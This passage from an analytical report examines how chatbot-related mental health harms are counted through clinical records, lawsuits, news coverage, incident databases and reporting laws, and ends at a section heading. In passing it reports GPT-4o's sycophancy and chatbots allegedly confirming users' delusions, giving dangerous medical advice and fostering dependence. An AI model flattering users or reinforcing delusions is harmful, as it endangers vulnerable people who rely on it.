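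The discussion section also describes the estimate as "conditional on a patient receiving a psychosis diagnosis". That would normally mean that all 215,712 people in the denominator had such a diagnosis, but one medical centre is very unlikely to have treated that many people with psychotic disorders in that time. The researchers probably mean that only patients with the diagnosis could count as cases. If so, the denominator includes many people who could not have entered the numerator, even if chatbot use had harmed them.

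The percentage among patients with psychosis could be much higher. If 5% of the 215,712 patients had a psychotic disorder, the 28 cases would be 0.26% of that group, 20 times the published figure. Bergson and colleagues do not report how many patients had a psychotic disorder. They write that their estimate "converges" with OpenAI's figure of 0.07%, but that figure refers to users active in a given week, not to patients over several years.

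### Why first episodes stand out

Seventeen of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (60.7%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 in the neutral group (17.6%). Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable to chatbots. Sheffield's explanation to Psychiatric News was that early symptoms are confusing and people experiencing them are "hungry for answers". Diel and colleagues similarly write in their review that people in a first episode often use search engines to ask about their delusional perceptions, and that a chatbot used instead may confirm the delusion.

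Chatbot use may also be easier to detect in first-episode patients. A doctor who meets someone with new psychosis has to look for a cause, and relatives are often there to help, whereas a middle-aged patient who comes alone for a repeat prescription has nobody to volunteer such information. Aquilina (2026), *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a British emergency department after a week of insomnia and bizarre behaviour. They had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot, some of which suggested that she had supernatural powers. In Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, the parents of a 19-year-old man in a first-episode programme reported after six weeks of treatment that he was becoming secretive and spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

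Asking first-episode patients about chatbots more often would not by itself explain the contrast with the neutral group. If staff asked every first-episode patient, they would record more harmless use, such as finding recipes, as well as more use involving delusions, and the contrast between the groups would stay the same. A false contrast would arise only if staff favoured recording harmful use over harmless use more strongly in first-episode notes than in other notes.

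The published counts show how strong this preference would have to be. Seventeen first episodes to 11 later ones in the AI psychosis group, against three to 14 in the neutral group, give an odds ratio of 7.2. Suppose that chatbots are equally harmful at every stage of illness, and that clinicians record use as follows:

| | Harmful use recorded | Harmless use recorded |
|---|---|---|
| First episode | 60% | 10% |
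| Later episodes | 25% | 30% |

These invented percentages would produce an odds ratio of 7.2 without any difference in vulnerability. Recording might well differ in this way, because a clinician writing a first-episode note has to explain why someone became ill and has little reason to mention that the patient asked a chatbot for recipes, while a therapist who sees a patient for years has many chances to record a passing remark. But the differences in the table are large, and selective recording probably does not explain the whole result. The result is also imprecise, because the two groups together contain only 45 patients. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 31, and much smaller differences in recording could produce an odds ratio near the lower end.

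The contrast with the AI-related content group, where only eight of 28 patients were in a first episode, is easier to explain by detection. Which group a patient is placed in depends partly on whether anyone documented chatbot use. A patient who believes that ChatGPT is sending secret messages belongs in the content group if nobody asks whether he uses it, but he may move to the AI psychosis group if someone asks and learns that he talks to it every night.

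Across these two groups, the notes documented chatbot use for 17 of 25 first-episode patients (68%) and 11 of 31 others (35%). That difference could arise if first-episode staff were about twice as likely to find out about chatbot use. Age could also contribute, because the content group was older than the AI psychosis group (median 36.5 compared with 27.5) and older patients may be less likely to use chatbots. Age is a weaker explanation for the contrast with the neutral group, whose median age was 29.

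The case definition may also favour first episodes. Raters had to decide whether chatbot use made a patient's psychosis worse, which is easier when the symptoms are new. In someone who has heard voices for 20 years, a modest deterioration can look like normal variation in symptoms. Almost half of the neutral group had schizophrenia, compared with a quarter of the AI psychosis group. Bergson also helped classify the chatbot use and decide which patients were in a first episode, so one judgement could have influenced the other.

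University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* describes a specialist who began asking patients already in psychosis care about chatbots, although he had not yet treated anyone whose psychosis a chatbot had triggered. In a clinic like his, detection might be as good among established patients as among new ones. Bergson and colleagues do not report how often Vanderbilt staff asked either group about chatbots.

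Patients with a first psychotic episode may also have had earlier psychiatric treatment. Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 25 had taken psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients must have taken it. The definition of a catalyst required new symptoms in a "previously healthy" person, and only three patients had never taken psychiatric medication. If a chatbot triggered a first psychosis in someone with a history of depression, the case might not qualify. The three catalyst cases therefore do not show that chatbots rarely start a psychosis.

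### More cases after GPT-4o

Vanderbilt clinicians documented 24 of the 28 AI psychosis cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. This version of ChatGPT became known for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Bergson and colleagues note this timing but say their study design cannot establish causation.

The months after the release make up 57% of the study period, so about 16 of the 28 cases would fall in those months even if the rate were constant. The actual rate was about 4.5 times as high after the release as before it, but the 95% confidence interval is wide (1.6 to 18) because there were few cases.

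Growth in chatbot use explains some of the remaining increase. ChatGPT became public the day before the study period began, so its use started near zero. Newton (2026), in *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*, reports on a British Psychological Society survey of 197 practitioners, who had seen a 49% rise over 12 months in the number of patients using AI for support. The survey is from October 2026 and a different country, and it depends on what patients tell their therapists, so it allows only a rough estimate. The midpoints of the periods before and after GPT-4o's release are about 20 months apart. At 49% growth per year, use would almost double in that time.

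Clinicians also became more aware of AI-related delusions. According to Psychiatric News, the Vanderbilt team searched the records because clinicians had noticed more patients arriving with them. People who have noticed a pattern tend to look for more examples, and some clinicians may have become more likely to write them down. Becker's Behavioral Health mentions a Vanderbilt psychologist who saw seven such patients in one year. If all seven met the study's definition, they could account for a quarter of its 28 cases. AI scribes may also have contributed if their use spread at Vanderbilt during these years, since Castro and colleagues found higher symptom scores in notes written with them.

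Together, modest assumptions about these factors come close to the observed number:

| Assumption | Expected cases after May 2024, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Constant rate of recorded cases | 16 |
| Use grows by 49% a year | 20 |
| Use grows by 49% a year, and clinicians record twice the share of cases after the release | 23 or 24 |
| Observed | 24 |

The doubling in recording is a guess. It would be unnecessary if use had grown faster, multiplying by about 2.4 each year, because that growth and the length of the period would explain the entire pattern. Such growth is plausible for a new product.

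GPT-4o's sycophancy could still have caused additional cases at the same time, but the timing is only weak evidence that it did. ChatGPT appears as the product in the notes for only 15 of the 28 cases, so patients in the other 13 may have used something else. Bergson and colleagues divide the cases at GPT-4o's release date, but the OpenAI account of its sycophancy that they cite appeared almost a year later, in April 2025. The later period also extends into 2026, after OpenAI had introduced newer models.

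Monthly counts would be a better test, especially if they included which model each patient had used. If GPT-4o were especially harmful, cases should rise as people start using it and fall as they move to other models. Growing use and awareness would not cause that fall. But Vanderbilt alone has too few cases for this test, with 28 in more than three years.

### The rising Danish trend

The Danish records also show an increase over time, but two sources differ on what increased. Olsen and colleagues report a rising rate of notes containing any of the search terms, including notes about harmless use. Aarhus University describes a rise in notes about potentially harmful use. If the increase covers all mentions, it could mean only that more patients were using chatbots or that more staff were writing about them.

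Some increase was inevitable because ChatGPT was not available to the public for the first three months of the study period, when notes could mention only older chatbots. Staff also had to learn the vocabulary. A nurse who wrote in early 2023 that a patient was talking to "a computer program" might have written "ChatGPT" two years later about the same behaviour, and the search would find only the later note.

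Alarming press coverage probably explains less of the Danish increase than of the one at Vanderbilt. The Danish study period ended two months before the *Wall Street Journal* reported the 56-year-old man's death, while Vanderbilt's continued for eight months afterward. But staff in Central Denmark may have heard about the risk unusually early, because Østergaard works at Aarhus University Hospital and had been writing about chatbots and delusions since 2023.

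The share of mentions that describe harm would be more informative than the number of mentions, because growth in chatbot use alone would leave the share unchanged. The share would still depend on which uses staff chose to record, and with only 38 harmful cases over almost three years, yearly shares would be very imprecise.

### Records from other health systems

No other health system appears to have published a comparable count by early December 2026, but at least one has a study planned. Morrin's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* proposes to search the anonymised records of a London mental health trust. The trust serves about 1.3 million people, roughly as many as Central Denmark. Its records are familiar to researchers who work with clinical text, and 24 of the 101 studies in Rao and colleagues' review used them.

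Morrin plans to measure how often the notes mention chatbots, which patients are most likely to use them and what they use them for. He will also read some psychosis patients' notes for signs that chatbots triggered or worsened their symptoms. The London records could show whether Denmark's 0.23% is typical if the search terms are similar enough, but they will miss any chatbot use that clinicians didn't record.

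Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, as López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. For patients who share their logs, the researchers could see which conversations were mentioned in the clinical record and whether the chatbot use began before or after the symptoms.

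## Lawsuits and news reports

Some harms that doctors never connect to a chatbot become public through lawsuits. In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In another case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

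Lawsuits are a very selective way of detecting harms, however. A harm has to meet several conditions before anyone can sue over it, and each condition excludes some kinds of harm more than others.

### What a harm needs to become a lawsuit

Only someone with legal standing can sue over a harm, usually the injured person or, after a death, a close relative. People who still believe what a chatbot told them have no reason to sue. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works sued in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had made them psychotic. Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group that represents them, says they were already "on the path to recovery" by then. Court records are much less likely to include people who never recover or who die without close family.

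The harm also has to be severe enough to justify the expense of a lawsuit. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together suits against OpenAI at the request of plaintiffs' lawyers. The lawyers estimated that preparing the first eight cases for trial would require sworn interviews with at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Few people would start such a case over a month of lost sleep or a habit that strained a marriage. Five of the eight cases concern deaths. All eight involve dependence on a chatbot, but as part of the explanation for a more serious harm.

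Claimants also need evidence of what the chatbot wrote, usually chat logs. If a user deleted the conversations, or died without leaving a password, relatives may never learn that a chatbot was involved. A court can order a company to hand over logs, but only after someone has learned enough to sue. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family waited three months for information while the Lebanese security forces investigated his devices, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

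A lawsuit also needs an identifiable company to sue, preferably one that can pay. This tends to exclude people who run a freely downloadable model on their own computer, since no company stores their conversations. It may soon exclude many users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the company entered bankruptcy in October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company and leaves injured people competing with its other creditors for payment. New suits over Character.AI could therefore become rarer even if the service harms as many people as before.

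American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the money they recover, so they look for cases they can win. A company being sued can blame the harm on a client's earlier illness or drug use. Tech Justice Law describes Mathias as healthy, with no history of mental health problems, and says the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. By contrast, nearly all the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis had taken psychiatric medication. If lawyers prefer clients without a psychiatric history, lawsuits will make chatbots appear to endanger healthy people more often than they do.

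Finally, the claimant has to sue in time. California generally allows two years for an injury or a death, with exceptions such as extra time for injured children. The first suit of this kind against OpenAI was filed in August 2025, so most claims over harms from ChatGPT's first nine months had expired before anyone had shown that such a suit was possible. Time limits also make it harder to sue over slow harms such as dependence, because it is unclear when the limit starts to run.

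The time limit matters when judging whether GPT-4o, the flattering version of ChatGPT, was especially dangerous. According to the memorandum that the plaintiffs filed with San Francisco Superior Court, all eight original cases involve GPT-4o and harms that arose in or after April 2025. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the lawyers were asking the court to handle the cases together. They had to show that the cases had a lot in common, so they had good reason to choose similar ones. Earlier models could have caused comparable harm without producing any lawsuits.

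This selection can greatly change the apparent mix of harms. As an invented example, suppose chatbots harm 1,000 people, of whom 10 die. If 20% of the deaths and 0.1% of the other harms lead to lawsuits, there would be two lawsuits over deaths and about one over all other harms. Deaths would then make up about two thirds of the lawsuits but 1% of the harms.

### The leading cases and the number of suits

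*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company over a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that his intimate conversations with the service's chatbots led to his death. Judge Conway refused to dismiss the founders from the case, but at that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true.

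No court decided whether the allegations were true. A filing of 7 January 2026 shows that the parties had agreed to settle, and the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The companies did not disclose the details, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026).

*Raine v. OpenAI* is still in progress. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains their argument that ChatGPT is a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy approved joint handling of their case and 11 others over the Raines' objection. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman. The parties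 were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, which affects how strict a legal standard OpenAI must meet.

| Litigation | Who is suing | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* and four related cases | Families | Settled in January 2026, terms undisclosed |
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, including *Raine* | Individuals and families | 33 coordinated suits on 1 December |
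| State suits against OpenAI | Florida and eight other states | Filed in June and October 2026 |
| *Doe v. OpenAI* | A mother and two children, proposed class action over children's data | Filed in October 2026 |

These suits are only part of AI litigation, and the number of suits does not measure how many people were harmed. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints against OpenAI over two days in October. Eight came from state attorneys general, who share the same lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages. One concerned the collection of children's data. Only four were by or for individuals who alleged that OpenAI's products had harmed them. Even that count depends on the source, because Tech Justice Law's announcement omits one of the four, *Gates v. OpenAI*.

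Filing dates reflect when lawyers were ready to file, not when harm happened. Lawyers filed seven of the original eight cases on the same day, 6 November 2025, so a graph of lawsuits by date would show a spike on that day.

### What courts can bring to light

Despite this selection, a lawsuit can produce far better evidence about a single case than a clinical note. A psychiatrist may write one sentence about a patient's chatbot use, whereas a complaint can quote the conversations at length. The suit over the death of Zane Shamblin, aged 23, made public what ChatGPT wrote to him on the morning he died. Charbel Habib told the broadcaster KQED, for its report *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son Mathias's sessions. With complete logs, an investigator can check whether a strange belief first appeared in the user's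 messages or in the chatbot's replies, which a doctor can rarely establish afterwards.

Lawyers who sign complaints can face penalties if the factual claims have no support, but complaints are not usually sworn. Sworn testimony and compulsory disclosure come later. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that companies can face extensive disclosure of their design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments, even if they eventually win. The lawyers in the San Francisco cases expect to get terabytes of data from OpenAI. In principle, that could include how often the company's systems flagged conversations like those in the suits, information that clinics don't have.

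The public may see only part of it. The same lawyers expect protective orders, which can keep documents confidential, and a settlement can end a case before anyone presents the documents at trial. Excerpts in a complaint are also biased, because the plaintiff's lawyers select them. A few alarming messages out of several thousand may be the ones that mattered, but a reader cannot judge that without seeing the rest.

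A complaint contains one side's allegations, and the labels in it are not diagnoses. The plaintiffs' memorandum attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight people in the original cases, including both teenagers who died by suicide, so a researcher who coded the cases from it would record a delusional disorder in every one. The lawyers who wrote the memorandum no longer represented the Raines at that point. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, calls the memorandum "a partisan presentation". Even simple facts in it need checking, since it gives Joshua Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another.

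A settlement does not establish whether AI use caused the alleged harm. A company may pay because it expects to lose, or because a trial would cost more and attract worse publicity. Families may accept because they cannot face years of litigation. The five settled cases therefore belong in a count of alleged harms, and the settlements are not a reason to reclassify them as confirmed or to remove them.

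### What the news covers

News reports cover people who never sue, but like lawsuits, they favour severe cases. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for articles about specific people whose mental health had deteriorated around the time they used a chatbot. They screened 214 articles and kept 71, which covered 36 different cases. Of the 61 entries with a coded outcome, 35 (57.4%) were suicide deaths and 12 (19.7%) were psychiatric hospitalisations.

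The medical evidence behind these reports was thin. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 entries, and police or medical documentation in just one. Only four of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned another possible explanation, and more than half gave no information about the person's psychiatric history. Readers would therefore struggle to tell whether AI use had contributed to the harm or only coincided with it.

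The percentages are also based on articles, not people, so a widely covered lawsuit can dominate the results. If ten newspapers cover one teenager's death and one newspaper covers a man's stay in hospital, deaths make up 91% of the articles but half of the cases. The review's abstract refers to the 61 entries as cases, but the review found only 36 cases.

If every case has a coded outcome and all the articles about a case received the same code, the published totals are consistent with anywhere from 10 to 30 suicide deaths among the 36 cases (28% to 83%). The number would be 10 if the 26 entries with other outcomes represent 26 different people, and 30 if they represent only six people, one for each of the other outcome categories. Chung and colleagues published their dataset, so someone could recount the outcomes by case.

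Weighting by article may also exaggerate the danger to children. Among entries with a known severity, deaths accounted for 19 of the 21 about minors (90.5%) and 17 of the 35 about adults (48.6%). These figures don't show that chatbot harms are nearly always fatal in teenagers, because parents may speak publicly or sue after a child's death but have good reason to keep quiet about a delusion from which their child recovered.

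News coverage depends partly on lawsuits. Of the 45 articles that the researchers coded for legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Even if none of the 26 uncoded articles did, lawsuits would appear in 59% of all 71 articles. The search went back to November 2022, but the articles date from 16 September 2025 to 19 January 2026. During those four months, lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI on a single day, and *Garcia* was settled. Adding cases from news reports to cases from lawsuits would count many people twice, and databases built from news coverage have the same problem.

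### Two very different pictures of harm

Suicide deaths, suicide attempts and self-harm account for 39 of the 61 coded news entries (64%). In the Danish psychiatric records, suicidality and self-harm were the main problem for only 16% of the harmed patients, even though that category also includes suicidal thoughts. Eating disorders were the main problem for almost as many patients, but the news review has no outcome category for them.

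Some of this contrast comes from the search terms. Chung and colleagues searched for words such as "suicide", "psychosis" and "self harm", but not for eating disorders, mania or obsessions. The Danish search did not depend on the type of symptom. The rest of the contrast is probably because clinics and newspapers notice different people. Someone with anorexia who asks a chatbot to count calories may be a familiar kind of patient to a clinic, but she is unlikely to interest a newspaper.

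Clinical records have the opposite weakness, because they can miss deaths. A teenager who dies without ever seeing a psychiatrist has no psychiatric notes to search, and this may well have been true of Mathias Habib. Deaths probably make up a smaller share of all harms than of those in the news, and may make up a larger share than of those in clinical records, but averaging the two percentages would not give the true share.

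### How publicity produces more cases

Publicity prompts families, lawyers and psychiatrists to look for cases. A mother who reads about the Raines may open her son's chat history for the first time, and a lawyer who sees a promising case may advertise for more. Each new case can become a news story that leads to further reports.

In drug safety, stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity, litigation or warnings rather than by a rise in harm. A well-known example began in New Zealand in 2007, when the maker of Eltroxin, a brand of the thyroid hormone thyroxine, changed the inactive ingredients of its tablets. According to *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009), the country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports of harm from thyroxine in 30 years. After the change, amid heavy news coverage, it received more than 1,400 in 18 months, about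 2,000 times the earlier yearly rate.

The active ingredient had not changed, so a 2,000-fold rise in harm is very hard to believe. Some patients may still have reacted to the new tablets, and others may have felt worse because they expected to. Many of the reported symptoms, such as tiredness, are also common in people who take thyroxine for an underactive thyroid, and the news reports gave patients a reason to connect them with the tablets.

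Something similar could explain much of the growth in chatbot litigation. The San Francisco group grew from eight proposed cases in November 2025 to 12 in early February 2026 and 33 by December. The lawyers had already told the court in 2025 that they were investigating "dozens" of other possible claimants, so part of the increase is a backlog of harms that happened before the first suits became famous. Some cases are new, such as that of Mathias Habib, who died eight months after the Raines sued.

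Publicity can make a count of harms more complete but its trend less accurate. Reports could even rise while harms fall. Nearly half of the news articles that Chung and colleagues coded for a company's response reported that the company had announced safety updates. If those updates worked, harm would have fallen as more families were learning to report it.

Researchers can partly separate a rise in harm from a rise in reporting by recording when each harm began as well as when someone reported it. Suppose a clinic receives 100 reports in the month after a major news story, and 70 of them concern episodes that began before the story appeared. Those 70 are delayed reports, not evidence of a new wave of illness. Counts for the most recent months need more caution, because many cases will not have been reported yet. Mathias's family sued almost six months after his death, so a count of lawsuits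 made that summer would have missed his case.

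## Incident databases and mandatory reports

Public databases turn news stories about AI harms into searchable entries. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers and human editors, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the first and 9,218 in the second. The OECD monitor also held 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. Both databases depend mainly on the news, so they over-represent deaths and lawsuits, as the news does. Their entries are also hard to use as counts of people harmed, because one entry can stand for any number of people.

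### From news story to entry

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit articles. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom submit stories they happen to read. An editor then decides whether the article describes a specific event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets a but-for test, under which the editor considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Hardly anyone can answer that for a worsening psychosis. But editors record public allegations without ruling on them, so they can accept a case if a source makes a clear enough claim. They add later articles and lawsuits about the same event to the existing entry.

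The OECD monitor is mostly automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Around 1,000 of the daily events involve AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the system keeps the most common label. Another model writes the summary and decides whether to merge the event with any of the ten most similar entries. The OECD reports around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one passage and 30 in another.

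The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. This limit suits a train crash better than a lawsuit, which can stay in the news for much longer. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and his parents' lawsuit was still making news more than a year later. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbot-related self-harm in 2025 and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three separate cases remained.

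More AI news also produces more entries. The OECD's own analysis found that the number of incidents was rising but their share of all AI-related news events was stable. A stable share could mean that AI is causing no more harm than before but getting more coverage, or that harm and coverage are growing at the same pace.

### What one entry can stand for

Entries about chatbots and mental health cover anything from no patients to a sizeable city's worth of users:

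- No patients: the OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) describes a test of five chatbots on simulated psychosis.
- One death: the AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT users experiencing suicidal ideation* lists Adam Raine's death as one incident with nine reports.
- Several people: the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1106* combines a man killed by police, a user arrested for domestic violence and several involuntary psychiatric commitments.
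- At least 12 hospitalisations and one death: the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Wave of Psychosis and Mental Health Crises* covers reports from psychiatrists.
- A whole study: the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* covers the Danish record search and its 38 patients.
- Hundreds of thousands of people a week: the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253* covers OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence.

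A researcher who counted entries would get six. Estimating the number of people in each entry would not help much either, because the last entry would account for most of the total.

The classification can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Olsen and colleagues claimed only that chatbot use might have contributed to their patients' symptoms. In the OECD's machine-written explanation, chatbot use "directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The mention of suicides presumably came from the news coverage around the study. The monitor also classed the simulated test as an incident, although nobody in it was ill and it should have been a hazard at most under the OECD's definitions.

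Human editors would probably have treated both differently. Atherton and McGregor's guide, dated October 2026, excludes failures that stay inside a test. It also files aggregate studies as "issues" if they do not identify individual events, and the Danish study reported only group totals. The database has not always applied this standard. Incident 1253, dated a year before this version of the guide, is a company's estimate about its users, although some of the attached reports describe people who were hospitalised or died.

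### A test against mandatory collision reports

Self-driving cars are a rare case where a news-based database can be checked against a fuller count. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

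The database recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the department recorded 0 to 22 collisions. A low count can still show a trend if the database catches a steady share of events, but here the two monthly counts barely moved together. Their correlation was 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no linear relationship. News often lags behind events, so the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a lag of two months, and it was not statistically significant.

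Small numbers explain part of the low correlation. If there were 8 collisions in an average month, with a standard deviation of 5, and newspapers covered a random 8% of them, the correlation would be only about 0.46, even though the share covered never changed. The observed correlation of 0.123 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.34, so on those assumptions it is still lower than expected from a steady random sample.

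Abraham and colleagues also checked whether the database could show what phase a risk was in. They used a rule to assign each month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", first from the news-based incidents and then from the mandatory reports. The two results matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, the measure used earlier for the Vanderbilt raters, corrects for chance:

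> kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

That is close to zero, and it amounts to 13 matching months out of 85, about five more than chance would give. (The researchers count 85 months, although the dates they give span only 74.)

Some of the disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 46 of those months. That put them in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, which the mandatory reports never produced. If those months are left out, 13 of the remaining 39 match and kappa rises to perhaps 0.15, which is still poor.

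The two series also count somewhat different things. The database series appears to include some incidents outside California and some crashes of Tesla cars under human supervision, while the mandatory reports include minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. The test shows that the monthly news count was a poor measure of the monthly number of collisions, but because of these differences it shows little about whether the database includes the most serious crashes.

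Reports also arrived late, with a mean delay of 170 days across all 75 vehicle incidents in the database since 2014. A few very late reports probably account for much of that average. If the researchers' delay model is lognormal, as is usual, its parameters imply a median of about 17 days. A recent fall in incidents may therefore disappear as late reports come in.

Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful about expert judgement. They argue that someone who knows the industry can spot the important changes in the entries, such as the company Cruise starting service in California in 2022 and stopping in 2023. But they had already analysed the mandatory reports when they looked for these changes, so the test was not blind.

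The figures for cars do not apply directly to psychiatric harm. A hospital stay for psychosis is more serious than a minor collision, so newspapers might cover a larger share of the cases they hear about, but they will hear about far fewer. A collision happens on a public street, usually leaves damage, and involves a company that knows its car was there. A worsening delusion may be apparent only to one relative, who may not know about the chatbot. Given how poorly news coverage tracked collisions, there is little reason to expect it to track delusions better. Chatbots have no equivalent of the California reports, so nobody can run the same test.

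### Slow harms and missing voices

An incident database can only record a harm that produces an event, and some harms never do. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,331 reported incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. The largest category of direct harm, with 475 incidents, was damage to a child's dignity or identity, and most of these involved sexualised images or sexual exploitation. Psychological harm was second with 409 incidents, including 79 of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm.

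Jiao and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of what hurts children most. A fake nude image of a classmate has a date, a victim and often a police report. They expect the databases to undercount harms that have none of these, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, gradual persuasion and lasting damage to a child's control over emotions.

Even when a slow harm becomes an incident, researchers can count the final event as the harm instead. The researchers assign each incident only one direct harm, so for Sewell Setzer, the teenager in the *Garcia* lawsuit, they recorded loss of life. They recorded his dependence on the chatbot under the cause, in a category for overreliance and misleadingly human-like design. That category is the main cause in 146 incidents, nearly twice the number with addiction or compulsive use as the harm.

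None of the 1,331 incidents contains a child's own account. Every account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or company. If a child drops her friends for a chatbot and her parents think she is doing homework, there is no obvious way for her case to enter the data. The incidents also come mostly from English-language sources, so children in non-English-speaking countries are probably even less visible.

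### Duties to report

Companies seldom report incidents on their own. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined 1,901 incidents linked to companies that file with the US securities regulator and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%. Several laws now require reports about AI, and older reporting rules cover medical devices and hospital care.

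| Duty | Who reports | What triggers a report | Can the public see it? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health | No | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident linked to the system | No | Main high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or later |
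| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches, loss of control | Only anonymised summaries, from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
| California companion-chatbot law (SB 243) | Operators of companion chatbots | None: an annual count of referrals to crisis services | Yes | First reports due July 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Much the same as SB 53 | No | Takes effect January 2027 |
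| US medical device reports | Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury; manufacturers also report some malfunctions | Yes, in the MAUDE database | In force |
| US hospital safety reports | Usually staff, under the hospital's own policy | An error, near miss or injury during care | Mostly no | In use; some states require reports of the worst events |

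SB 53 and the RAISE Act target disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. One patient's delusions fall far below that threshold, and even a thousand such cases probably wouldn't meet it, since each patient would have become ill separately. Mengesha and colleagues describe both laws as narrower than the European rules.

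California's companion-chatbot law is much closer to the subject, but it counts referrals to crisis services rather than harms. Operators have to report the number of referrals and their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. A company that improves its detection will report more referrals even if its users are no worse off, and a company that misses every suicidal user can report zero. The reports do not include the number of users, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Someone with delusions who never mentions suicide would probably not appear in the count. It is also debatable whether a general chatbot such as ChatGPT meets the law's definition of a companion.

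### Reports about AI used in care

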